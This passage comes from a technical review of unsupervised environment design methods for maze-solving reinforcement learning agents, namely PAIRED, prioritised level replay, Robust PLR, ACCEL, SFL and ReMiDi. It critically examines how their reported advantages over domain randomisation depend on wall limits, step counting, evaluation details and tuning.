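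Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give several reasons why the generator is difficult to train in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. The generator makes about fifty choices before it receives a single reward, so it is hard to work out which walls helped. The number of possible mazes is huge, and both students keep changing, so a maze that earned a high reward earlier in training may now earn none. In their maze experiments, the generator often settled on a narrow range of designs before training ended.

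The protagonist can also fall permanently behind the antagonist. In a car-racing task, the generator found tracks that only the antagonist could drive. The antagonist kept outperforming the protagonist even when the tracks became very simple, so the generator had no incentive to build harder ones. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive a plain round track. Mediratta and colleagues tried three changes: a bonus for keeping the networks' choices varied, a random level editor in place of the learned generator, and an extra training signal for the protagonist to imitate the antagonist.

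### What the minimax-regret theorem promises

The main theoretical argument for PAIRED treats the generator and the antagonist as a single player whose opponent is the protagonist. One side's gain is the other side's loss. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist then follows a minimax regret policy:

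π ∈ argmin over π of max over θ and π′ of [V^θ(π′) − V^θ(π)]

No other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. The proof is a short application of the standard minimax theorem for zero-sum games.

The condition that the generator and the antagonist act as one player matters because, without it, the three players can reach an equilibrium in which the protagonist has learned nothing. In this equilibrium, neither student ever moves and the generator builds only impossible mazes. Neither student can improve, and the generator gains nothing by building a solvable maze, because both students would stand still in it. If the generator and antagonist could change together, they could switch to a solvable maze and a policy that solves it. PPO updates the two networks separately, so it doesn't guarantee such a coordinated change. Without the condition, the paper proves only that the protagonist does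 at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is also true if neither student ever moves.

Training is not guaranteed to reach any equilibrium. In practice, researchers stop after a fixed number of steps, while all the networks are still changing.

Even a true minimax regret policy may not solve every solvable maze. Dennis and colleagues prove that it does if some policy can solve them all and if the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than both the spread of rewards among successes and the spread among failures. The standard maze reward doesn't meet the second condition. Successes earn anything from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of nearly 0.9, while the slowest success is only 0.1 above failure. If the best possible return in some maze is 0.7, failing it gives a regret of 0.7. A policy that already has a regret of 0.8 in another maze can therefore fail this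 one without raising its maximum regret.

### Replaying random levels

Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws random levels, keeps the ones that look useful and returns to them later, without a learned generator. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel designed it for environments such as Procgen, whose levels come from seeds (*Prioritized Level Replay*, 2020). PLR only needs a way to identify each level and load it again.

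Before each episode, PLR decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one. The agent plays the level and learns from it, and the program gives the level a score. The score comes from PPO's second network, the value network. A large error in its predictions suggests that there is still something to learn. At step t the one-step error is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward and V(s_t) is the predicted return from the current situation. The program adds up the errors from step t to the end of the episode and gives less weight to later ones. It then takes the absolute value of the sum and averages over all steps.

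The reasoning behind this score is that the agent always fails on a level far beyond its ability, so the value network soon learns to predict failure there and its error is small. On a level the agent is just beginning to solve, the result varies and the predictions are often wrong. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expected replay to keep selecting levels at the edge of the agent's ability without any outside measure of difficulty.

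Scores go out of date as the agent changes, so PLR also favours levels that it hasn't replayed for a long time. The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_S(i) + ρ × P_C(i)

P_S is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where rank is the level's rank by score. P_C is proportional to the number of episodes since the level was last used. The constant ρ sets the balance between them, and β sets how strongly PLR favours the top ranks. Two simpler rules, weighting levels by raw score and always picking the highest-scoring level, tended to do worse.

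With the settings of the 2021 maze experiments (ρ = 0.3, β = 0.3 and 4,000 stored levels), the top-ranked level gets about 61% of replays from its score alone, and the second gets about 6%. But every replay updates the level's score, so when the agent masters the top level, its value errors there shrink and another level takes its place. When the store is full, a new level enters only if it scores higher than the level with the lowest replay probability, which it then replaces.

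### Two estimates of regret, and Robust PLR

The absolute value error gives the same score to a result that is worse than predicted and one that is better by the same amount. Jiang and colleagues (2021) argued that this score doesn't generally measure regret and can lead to policies with erratic results. They used two other scores, which have since become the usual estimates of regret.

**Positive value loss** (PVL) counts only the moments at which things went better than the value network predicted:

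PVL = (1/T) × Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k, 0)

T is the length of the episode, and λ is a constant that, together with γ, sets how quickly the weight of later errors fades. In the maze experiments γλ is about 0.945, so an error at the goal counts about half as much for the step 12 steps earlier and only 6% as much for the step 50 steps earlier. The same error therefore produces a lower average in a longer episode. If the value network predicts the same return all the way to the goal, an unexpected success after 50 steps scores nearly four times as high as an equally unexpected one after 200.

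**Maximum Monte Carlo** (MaxMC) compares the predictions with the best return the agent has ever achieved on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

Here R_max is used in place of the optimal return. It doesn't fall when the agent later does worse, so it depends less on the current policy than PVL does. But it only reflects returns the agent has already achieved.

Robust PLR makes one further change by training the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels so that the program can score them, but PPO doesn't use that data. The maze experiments used a replay rate of one half, so about half of the agent's experience doesn't directly update the policy.

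The reason for discarding it comes from the minimax-regret argument. Ordinary PLR has in effect two teachers, one that picks high-regret levels and one that picks levels at random. Training on the random teacher's levels favours policies that do well in typical mazes, even if they do worse in the worst case. Let q be the share of training that comes from the regret-maximising teacher, and suppose that returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q) of the smallest possible. Maze returns lie between 0 and 1, so with q = 0.5 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret in a maze can't exceed 1 anyway. With q = 0.95 the bound is 0.1, and with q = 1, the value Robust PLR uses, it is zero.

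This theorem also requires an equilibrium and assumes that the teacher maximises true regret. Robust PLR instead maximises estimated regret over the random levels it has drawn, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't describe what it achieves.

REPAIRED, also introduced in the 2021 paper, combines the two approaches. It keeps PAIRED's generator and gives each student its own store of levels to replay. The students play newly built levels only so that the levels can be scored, and they learn from the replayed ones.

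### Editing good levels

PLR can keep only levels that were drawn at random, and random drawing will almost never produce, for example, a layout with four proper rooms. ACCEL makes small changes to levels that have already scored well. Jiang says ACCEL is modelled on two earlier evolutionary methods, Minimal Criteria Coevolution and POET. POET evolves levels along with a population of agents and uses hand-set limits on reward to discard levels that are too easy or too hard. ACCEL instead trains one agent and filters levels by estimated regret.

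*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* describes ACCEL, which starts from empty rooms in the maze experiments. About 80% of the time, ACCEL picks a stored level, trains the agent on it and then makes five random edits, each of which adds a wall, removes one or moves the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL scores the level by PVL. ACCEL stores high-scoring levels and may later train the agent on them and edit them again. The rest of the time, it draws a new level from the generator and scores it, as Robust PLR does.

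Complex layouts can build up in this way over many generations. Going from an empty room to a four-room layout with 21 walls takes at least five rounds of edits, and each intermediate level must score well enough to stay in the store. Nothing steers the edits towards rooms or corridors, which appear only if levels containing parts of them are difficult for the agent.

ACCEL relies on the assumption that a small edit to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level. In mazes this is only roughly true. Adding a wall in a doorway can make a maze impossible to solve, and removing a wall can open a shortcut to the goal. Some bad edits do little harm, because the program scores every edited level before the agent can train on it. Abrupt changes can even help. The paper shows three descendants of the same level in which the agent's first view is similar but the way to the goal differs,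 so the agent has to explore instead of repeating a familiar route.

Editing can also make the store less varied. In a smaller task with lava, the researchers traced the highest-scoring levels back to their ancestors. A larger share of these levels came from only ten ancestors when the store held 4,000 levels and no fresh random ones than when it held 10,000 with 10% fresh levels. The researchers expected larger environments to need a separate mechanism to keep levels diverse.

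### Training on levels the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two estimates on trained agents, found that neither tracked what it should, and proposed a simpler score. If p is the agent's success rate on a level, its learnability is

p × (1 − p)

One way to choose training levels is to score each by multiplying the agent's success rate by its failure rate. This product is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. There are three justifications for using it. The success rate is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and the failure rate is the room for improvement, so the product roughly measures expected improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues showed that, in two simple learning problems, picking the level with the highest product gives the largest expected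 improvement at each step. The product is also the variance of a success-or-failure result, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

Sampling for learnability (SFL) alternates between searching for levels and training the agent. With the default settings, it draws 5,000 random levels and has the agent play each for 2,000 steps without learning. It then keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of the 256 levels in each training batch come from this set and the other half are new random levels. SFL then discards the set and searches again.

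SFL needs repeated attempts to score a level, but it doesn't need a value network or a best return. If episodes are limited to 250 steps, an agent that never finds the goal gets eight attempts in 2,000 steps. In eight attempts, an agent with a true success rate of 5% on a level has about a one in three chance of solving it at least once. Two such levels can therefore get quite different scores by luck.

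SFL has no minimax-regret guarantee, because it doesn't try to maximise regret and half of its training levels are random. Robust PLR was designed to avoid training on random levels.

### Four levels compared

A small example shows where these methods agree and differ. Suppose an agent faces four levels and earns 1 for reaching the goal, however long it takes, and 0 for failing. The first level is impossible. The second is solvable, but the agent has never solved it. The agent solves the third half the time and the fourth 95% of the time.

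Suppose also that the value network predicts the agent's true success rate p on each level throughout the episode and, for simplicity, that γ and λ are 1. MaxMC is then 1 − p for any level the agent has solved at least once. PVL counts a success as 1 − p, the amount by which it exceeds the prediction, and a failure as zero. Because the agent succeeds with probability p, the average PVL is p(1 − p), which equals the learnability.

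| Level | Success rate | Best possible return | True regret | Learnability | MaxMC | PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solved 95% of the time | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

The second level has the highest regret, but neither estimate distinguishes it from the impossible one. The agent has failed every attempt at both, so R_max is 0 for each. If the value network wrongly predicts some chance of success, MaxMC becomes negative. Only evidence from outside the agent's own attempts can distinguish the two levels, such as a shortest path computed by a program or another agent's success in reaching the goal.

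| Method | Level it would favour |
|---|---|
| DR | None; it draws all four equally often |
| Worst-case adversary | The impossible or the never-solved level, which tie at a return of 0 |
| A teacher that knows true regret | The never-solved level |
| PAIRED | The never-solved level if the antagonist can solve it; otherwise the half-solved one |
| PLR, with absolute value error | The half-solved level |
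| Robust PLR, with MaxMC | The half-solved level |
| ACCEL, with PVL | The half-solved level, which it then edits |
| SFL | The half-solved level |

PAIRED makes its second choice because it estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. This estimate can be positive even when the two agents are equally good and should produce no regret. With four attempts each, their estimated regret on the half-solved level is about 0.44, because the antagonist has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once and the protagonist averages 0.5.

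The replay methods and SFL agree on this example, but one lucky success would make their rankings differ. Suppose the agent starts to solve the second level once in a hundred attempts. After the first success, R_max is 1 but the value network still predicts almost certain failure, so MaxMC rises to about 0.99. Robust PLR would now rank that level above all the others. Its learnability is only 0.0099, so SFL would rank it below the level that the agent has nearly mastered.

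Both choices have some merit. The rare success shows that the level is solvable and that the agent has a lot to gain. But 99 attempts in 100 end without any reward, so practising there may teach the agent very little. SFL relies on the agent improving at other levels first, until it can solve this one more often.

### When regret cannot be removed

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent could still stop learning too early even if the method maximised true regret and reached an equilibrium.

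One example adds two T-shaped mazes to a set of ordinary ones. The goal is in the left arm of one T and the right arm of the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. It earns 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. Its best policy across both is to guess, which earns 0 on average, while a policy made for either maze alone would earn 1. The agent's regret is therefore 1, and training cannot reduce it. In the ordinary mazes, success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0, so regret is never more than 0.9.

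A teacher that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing the two T-mazes, each half the time. The agent has nothing left to learn in them and never practises on the ordinary mazes. The minimax-regret theorem still holds but guarantees little, because an agent that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze has a worst-case regret of 1, the lowest possible.

The proposed repair breaks ties among minimax regret policies. It first solves the usual minimax-regret game, then removes the levels the teacher chose and solves a new one on the rest. In the new game, the agent must keep its earlier behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that could occur in any removed level. The process repeats until it has covered every level. Each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and can't increase the worst-case regret on the others. Beukman and colleagues call the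 result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy.

The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this with a series of level stores. It runs Robust PLR with the first store for a fixed time and then starts a second. It excludes from the second store any level that the agent can't distinguish from those in the first, and it updates the policy only on the parts of an episode that differ from those earlier levels. In the T-maze experiment, Robust PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on T-mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and did better on the test suite.

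The damage is clearer in an experiment where an agent has to pull the correct one of 64 levers. On some levels it can see which lever is correct, and on others it has to guess, for ten times the reward or penalty. Robust PLR trained its agent almost only on the guessing levels. When the correct lever was visible, that agent still did no better than chance, while the ReMiDi agent was always right.

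ReMiDi has practical limits. It has to determine whether a given sequence of observations could have occurred in an earlier level, which is easy to compute in these small environments but not in general. In theory it may need as many rounds as there are levels, though a few rounds, such as four, can approximate this. Its guarantee also depends on reaching an equilibrium several times rather than once.

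Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to have regret that training can't remove, and they say stalling has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. But ordinary mazes also contain some of this regret, because the agent has to search for the goal and is compared with a policy made for that one maze, which can go straight there. If the direct route takes 20 steps and the search takes 150, the regret under the MiniGrid reward is 0.47, even though the agent succeeded. A teacher that used exact regret would tend to favour mazes where the goal is near the start but in the last place the agent looks.

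Learnability has the same problem as regret. An agent that has to guess in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the level gets the highest possible learnability score, 0.25, although the agent can't improve. The score is high whenever the agent's results are inconsistent, even if the cause is missing information rather than a skill it could still learn. SFL would not stall completely, because half of its training levels are random.

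### Newer additions

Recent methods mostly keep the replay scheme and change how the teacher scores or produces levels. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025) score levels by novelty as well as regret. Their method fits a statistical model to the situations and actions that the agent has already experienced, and a level gets a high novelty score if it leads the agent to combinations that are unlikely under the model. The method can therefore favour a level that gives the agent new experience even when the value network's errors there are small.

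Hierarchical methods use a teacher to control how levels are generated. The teacher observes the agent's results on a set of evaluation levels, sets the parameters for the next training levels, and gets a reward when those results improve. It therefore learns from the agent's progress over time, whereas PLR scores each level separately.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses PLR with levels generated by a learned model of the environment instead of a hand-written simulator. The replay rule is the same mixture of score and time since last use, but each new level also gets a randomly chosen range of episode lengths.

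## Do designed curricula beat random mazes?

Between 2020 and 2023, several papers reported that agents trained on designed or selected mazes solved far more of the test suite than agents trained by domain randomisation (DR), which draws every maze at random. In a new implementation in 2024, there was hardly any difference. The scores of the more elaborate methods had barely changed, but DR's average solved rate was 0.69, compared with between 0.55 and 0.62 in earlier code.

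### The first comparison

Dennis and colleagues trained five agents with each method and gave every agent ten attempts at each test maze. PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of their attempts at Labyrinth and 18% at Maze. Agents trained against a worst-case adversary succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained with domain randomisation never solved either maze. Agents from all three methods found tests that changed only the number of walls easy, although those trained against the worst-case adversary did clearly worse with 50 walls.

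These results come from few attempts. The 18% on Maze is 9 successes in 50 attempts at a single layout. One agent that nearly always succeeds could have produced all nine.

A bigger problem is that PAIRED's generator could try to place 50 walls, while the random mazes were limited to 25 attempts, as Jiang and colleagues disclosed in 2021. Twenty-five random placements cover about 23 squares and fifty cover about 43, so the DR agents trained in much emptier grids, with fewer corridors and dead ends. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50 placements, PAIRED did worse than DR. PAIRED's advantage in 2020 may therefore have come more from denser training mazes than from a generator that adapts to the agent.

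### Replay in sparse mazes

With 50 placements, DR already solved most of the suite, so the replay methods had little room to improve on it. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments with 25. This makes differences between methods easier to detect, but it does so by using a setting in which random mazes provide poor training.

They trained ten agents per method for 250 million steps and gave each agent 100 attempts at each of eight mazes. The table shows average returns for five of the mazes and across all eight. Returns are lower than solved rates because agents get a smaller reward for solving a maze slowly.

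| Test maze | DR | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Domain randomisation did about as well as Robust PLR in rooms and corridors, but its return in Maze was close to zero. Most of Robust PLR's advantage came from the branching mazes and the spirals.

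Robust PLR's lead over ordinary PLR is within the margin of error at 250 million steps. Jiang and colleagues found a significant lead over both PLR and DR only after training Robust PLR for 500 million steps, which raised its mean return to 0.7. They chose this comparison because Robust PLR needs twice as many steps to make the same number of network updates.

### Editing levels, and a repaired PAIRED

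The experiments in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* used random mazes with 0 to 60 wall placements. Five agents were trained with each method, and each agent made 100 attempts at each of twelve test mazes. The table gives solved rates for six of the mazes and the average across all twelve.

| Test maze | DR | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
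| SmallCorridor | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Four Rooms | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Labyrinth | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Maze | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

ACCEL's lead over Robust PLR is statistically significant. It also doesn't depend on starting from empty rooms, because a version that edits random mazes averaged 0.88. Robust PLR's lead over DR is less certain. The standard errors are 0.04 and 0.05, so a gap of 0.09 is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference.

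Results on individual mazes depend heavily on a few agents. DR's solved rate on Labyrinth averages 0.45 across five agents, with a standard error of 0.23, which is about the largest possible for five agents with that average. This implies that roughly two of the agents solved the maze every time, two never did, and one succeeded about a quarter of the time. Five hundred attempts at one maze therefore provide little more information than five attempts at training an agent.

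Mediratta and colleagues then tried to make PAIRED match the newer methods. With 0 to 60 placements and five agents per method, the original PAIRED averaged 0.21 and ACCEL 0.61. A stronger bonus for varied choices raised PAIRED to 0.52. With 25 placements, PAIRED rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when the protagonist also imitated the antagonist, close to Robust PLR's 0.64. Imitation without the bonus lowered the score to 0.18.

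In another experiment with ten agents per method, they replaced PAIRED's generator with ACCEL's random editor and kept the imitation. This combination averaged 0.79, against 0.75 for ACCEL. A learned teacher, or at least a two-student method, can therefore match replay and editing. But none of these maze comparisons includes DR, so they can't show that any method beats random mazes.

ACCEL averaged 0.90 in the 2022 paper, but 0.61 and 0.75 in two later experiments by Mediratta and colleagues. To explain the gap, they point to how the attempts were counted. The 2022 evaluation ran attempts in several parallel processes, which favours short episodes, while Mediratta and colleagues ran them one after another.

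For example, suppose an agent solves half its mazes, each in 50 steps, and fails the rest after the full 250 steps. Thirty-two copies run at once, each starting a new episode when it finishes one, and the program stops after 100 finished episodes. By step 200 there are about 30 successes and no failures, because each failure takes 250 steps. About 60 of the 100 finished episodes are successes, so the measured solved rate is about 60% instead of 50%.

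That can't explain why Mediratta and colleagues themselves got 0.61 with five agents and 0.75 with ten. If the ten include the original five, the other five averaged 0.89. Chance differences between training runs could easily be larger than the differences between methods.

### Three code bases side by side

Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024), in *JaxUED*, wrote new implementations of the main methods and compared them with two older code bases: *dcd*, the PyTorch code from the 2021 experiments, and the *minimax* library. They trained ten agents per method and tested them on the maze suite from *minimax*. The average solved rates were:

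| Code base | DR | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcd | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| minimax, first version | 0.55 | 0.63 | – | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| JaxUED, at most 60 walls | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| JaxUED, at most 25 walls | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.46 | – |

The *dcd* row combines results from two earlier papers, whose figures match its scores and error margins to the second decimal. The DR and Robust PLR scores match those from the 2022 ACCEL experiments, which used five agents per method and the parallel evaluation. The PAIRED score matches the version with the stronger bonus, not the original. The ACCEL score matches the ten-agent experiment by Mediratta and colleagues. The row therefore mixes two ways of counting attempts and different lengths of training. Coward and colleagues label the error margins as standard deviations, but the original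 papers report them as standard errors. For DR, the standard deviation would be about 0.11 instead of 0.05.

The scores in the *minimax* row come from the first version of that work, and its developers later acknowledged important bugs in the initial release. The DR score of 0.55 is therefore poor evidence that random mazes train weak agents.

In JaxUED, DR is 0.03 behind PLR and ACCEL and 0.03 ahead of Robust PLR. Given ten agents per method and the reported spread between them, each difference is roughly one standard error, which chance could easily produce. An experiment of this size would easily have detected a gap like the 0.15 between DR and Robust PLR in the *minimax* row.

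With at most 25 walls, DR has the highest average. Coward and colleagues call its lead significant, but the averages in the table support a weaker claim. DR is clearly ahead of PAIRED, but it leads PLR and Robust PLR by only about 1.4 and 1.7 standard errors.

The 2024 result shows that a good implementation of DR performs about as well as the replay methods on this suite, not that random mazes are better than chosen ones. Any remaining advantage is too small to detect with ten agents per method.

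### The wall limit

The maximum number of walls has a large effect on every method. In JaxUED, raising it from 25 to 60 increased the average solved rate by 0.15 for DR, 0.20 for Robust PLR, 0.25 for PLR and 0.44 for PAIRED. A difference this large is enough to explain the 2020 result, in which only the DR agents had the lower limit.

The wall limit doesn't explain why domain randomisation (DR) did so much better in 2024 relative to the replay methods. If sparse mazes hurt DR most, replay should have its greatest advantage at 25 walls, as it did in 2021. In JaxUED, DR beats replay at 25 walls, and replay gains more than DR from the higher limit. Replay may gain more because it can only select from mazes the random generator draws, and a sparse generator rarely draws one with a long route.

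The two 25-wall settings may also differ. Jiang and colleagues made 25 wall placements in every random maze, whereas 25 is the maximum in JaxUED. If JaxUED picks the number of walls uniformly from zero to 25, its mazes have about half that many on average.

### Whose steps count

Researchers can give two methods equal training by matching either the number of network updates or the number of environment steps. These measures are equivalent for DR, because the agent learns from every step. However, Robust PLR and ACCEL use many of their steps only to score mazes, and PAIRED also trains a second student.

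The table below shows the difference for the usual batch of 8,192 steps, assuming a replay rate of 0.5 for Robust PLR and 0.8 for ACCEL, with an edit after every ACCEL replay. The PAIRED figures include both students' steps and the protagonist's updates, but not the steps the generator takes to build mazes.

| Method | Steps simulated for each step learned from | Updates in 246 million steps | Steps needed for 20,000 updates |
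|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 1 | 30,000 | 164 million |
| Robust PLR | 2 | 15,000 | 328 million |
| ACCEL | 2.25 | 13,333 | 369 million |
| PAIRED | 2 | 15,000 | 328 million |

The 2022 ACCEL experiments compared DR, Robust PLR and ACCEL after 20,000 updates, by which point DR had received less than half as much simulation as ACCEL. In the 2021 experiments with 50 placements, DR went on to solve most of the suite by 500 million steps, so the DR agents in the 2022 comparison may still have had much to learn.

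Comparing methods after the same number of updates is a sensible way to measure how useful each training maze is. But a comparison meant to show which method to use with a fixed amount of simulation should count every step. Coward and colleagues do this in their main analysis, giving each method exactly 245,760,000 steps.

The comparison with the older code bases instead follows the older conventions for counting steps. PAIRED gets twice as many steps as DR because only the protagonist's steps count, and ACCEL gets extra steps for its edited mazes. ACCEL's 0.72 therefore took more simulation than DR's 0.69, which makes the small gap even less impressive.

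Step counting can't explain the whole change since 2021 either. Jiang and colleagues compared DR and Robust PLR after 250 million steps each. DR made about twice as many updates, but its mean return was 0.4, compared with 0.6 for Robust PLR.

### Unfinished episodes

A less obvious difference is what happens to an unfinished episode when a batch ends. In the JaxUED version of PLR, the program picks a maze and runs the agent in it for 256 steps. If the agent finishes early, it restarts the same maze. After 256 steps, the program updates the network and moves on to new mazes, abandoning any unfinished episode.

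Repeating a maze helps replay methods, because several attempts give a more reliable score for it, but it is wasteful for DR. An agent that needs 50 steps per maze would finish five episodes per batch in each environment, all in the same maze. Across 32 parallel environments, it would see 32 different mazes per batch instead of 160.

Cutting episodes short also removes some of the most useful ones. If the agent solves a maze in 60 steps and starts again, it has 196 steps left in the batch. If the next attempt needs 200 steps, the batch ends before the agent reaches the goal, and the program never records the reward. This rarely happens to quick successes, so the agent learns less from long searches, which matter most in the hard test mazes.

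Coward and colleagues separated their DR code from their PLR code for this reason. Their DR agent gets a new maze after every episode, and an unfinished episode continues into the next batch, which they contrast with earlier implementations such as *minimax*. This difference is a plausible reason for DR's rise from 0.55 to 0.69, but they did not compare the old and new treatments with everything else held fixed, which would need only one change to the code.

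### Tuning the baseline

A method with more settings to tune has more chances to do well. For the 2021 mazes, Jiang and colleagues tuned settings that all methods share, such as the number of passes through each batch. For PLR they also considered two replay rates, three store sizes, two values of β and two scoring rules, or 24 combinations. DR has none of these extra settings, so it had no second search.

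They chose the settings by performance on Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, three of the mazes they also reported as tests. Mediratta and colleagues used the same three. Choosing settings this way favours whichever method had more settings tried, even if the extra settings make no real difference. Dennis and colleagues had used separate validation mazes, including a different labyrinth and a room layout that was not in the test.

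The JaxUED comparison may instead favour DR. Coward and colleagues used the same learning settings for every method: a discount factor of 0.995, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a small bonus for varied actions. These match the best settings for DR in the *minimax* library's published search. For the replay methods, Robust PLR and ACCEL, the best settings in that search were a discount factor of 0.999, three times the learning rate and no bonus, so these methods might have scored higher in JaxUED with settings of their own.

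The match also helps narrow down why DR improved. DR scored 0.55 in the first *minimax* release and 0.69 in JaxUED. If the first release used the published settings, both runs had the same discount factor, learning rate and bonus, so tuning those can't account for the difference. The bugs in the first release and the handling of unfinished episodes are more likely causes.

### What the regret estimates select

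Replay methods have little advantage over drawing mazes at random if their scores favour mazes the agent has already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues found in *No Regrets* that the usual regret estimates tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret. The replay stores held levels that the agent already solved 84% to 97% of the time.

These measurements come from JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot steers around obstacles, so the percentages don't carry over directly to MiniGrid. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and its maximum is 0.25. It is 0.13 at a success rate of 84% and 0.03 at 97%.

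The same thing can happen in a grid maze. Suppose the goal is at the end of one of two corridors, and the agent can't tell which. It always finds the goal, in 30 steps if it guesses correctly and in 110 if it doesn't. With the usual MiniGrid reward, these attempts earn 0.892 and 0.604, an average of 0.748.

Suppose that the value network predicts the average return throughout each episode and that γ and λ are 1. The best return is 0.144 above the average, so the maze's MaxMC score is 0.144. Its PVL score is half that, 0.072, because the agent does better than predicted only half the time. Both scores are positive even though the agent has nothing more to learn about reaching the goal.

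By contrast, a maze that the agent solves once in ten attempts, always in 110 steps, has an average return of 0.060. PVL scores it at 0.054, below the mastered maze, while MaxMC scores it at 0.544, correctly ranking it above the mastered maze. With realistic settings, PVL favours easy mazes even more, because the same surprise scores higher in a short episode.

Results from MiniGrid provide some evidence of the same tendency. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* tested agents from different stages of training on 20 levels taken from ACCEL's store after 20,000 updates, and on those levels' ancestors. The final agent performed well on all of them, but an agent from early in training could reliably solve only those with few walls and short routes.

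This sample shows that the store contained levels the agent had mastered, but also that ACCEL had led the agent through progressively harder levels. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that the mazes PLR replayed had longer routes than the random mazes it drew them from, and that these routes grew longer during training. The estimates evidently carry some information about difficulty, but a method could use them to build a harder curriculum and still spend many of its updates on mazes the agent can already solve.

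Sampling for learnability (SFL) is meant to avoid that waste by measuring success rates directly. Rutherford and colleagues reported that it did better than the existing methods in both MiniGrid and JaxNav. To show how much of that gain comes from choosing mazes well, an experiment would have to compare SFL with a DR agent as strong as the one in JaxUED at the same number of steps, counting the steps SFL uses to search for mazes.

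### Larger mazes

The strongest remaining evidence for designed curricula comes from mazes much larger than those in training. On the 51 by 51 perfect mazes, ACCEL agents solved 53%, Robust PLR agents solved 25%, and DR, PAIRED and the worst-case adversary all failed. Each method had five agents, and each agent made 100 attempts. These were the same agents used in the 2022 tests on the standard suite.

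The DR agents in this comparison were weak by later standards. After about 164 million training steps, they solved only 45% of the smaller perfect mazes. Their failure at 51 by 51 is unsurprising, because a long search gives an unreliable policy many more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance of getting lost in each stretch of corridor, and a large maze is like six small ones in a row. An agent that solves 45% of small mazes would then solve 0.45^6, or less than 1%, of large ones. ACCEL solved 93% of the smaller mazes, so the same calculation gives it 65%.

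A modest improvement in reliability can therefore look like a new ability when the test maze is large. By the same reasoning, a DR agent that solved 80% of the smaller mazes would solve about 26% of the large ones, roughly as many as Robust PLR did. The calculation is crude, since some layouts are harder than others and some errors set the agent back more than others. But it shows why one DR agent's score of zero isn't enough to tell whether random training works at this size. Coward and colleagues report results for their stronger DR agents on the standard suite, but not on 51 by 51 mazes.

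Newer methods also need a fair comparison with random mazes. Teoh, Li and Varakantham, for example, add a novelty score to replay and editing. Such a method may do better than PLR or ACCEL and still offer little over random mazes. A fair test would give the domain randomisation (DR) baseline the same range of wall counts and total number of steps, tune its settings separately, and let its episodes carry over from one batch to the next.

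## How far can the scores be trusted?

An average solved rate depends on which mazes are in the test suite, how the researchers chose their training settings, and chance differences between training runs. The error margins in most maze papers account only for the chance differences.

### A dozen hand-picked mazes

Researchers designed or picked each test maze because it seemed to test something useful, and the list grew from paper to paper, so the mazes are not a random sample from a larger population. Rutherford and colleagues call such mazes arbitrary and argue that scores on them don't represent an agent's general performance.

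If one method always solves a maze and another never does, that maze alone adds 0.125 to the first method's lead in an average over eight mazes, and 0.083 in an average over twelve. In the 2022 experiments, Robust PLR's total lead over domain randomisation (DR) was 0.09.

The scores for individual mazes in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* make it possible to recalculate the leads with different lists of mazes.

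| Mazes in the average | Robust PLR's lead over DR | ACCEL's lead over Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| The eight from the 2021 experiments | 0.12 | 0.26 |
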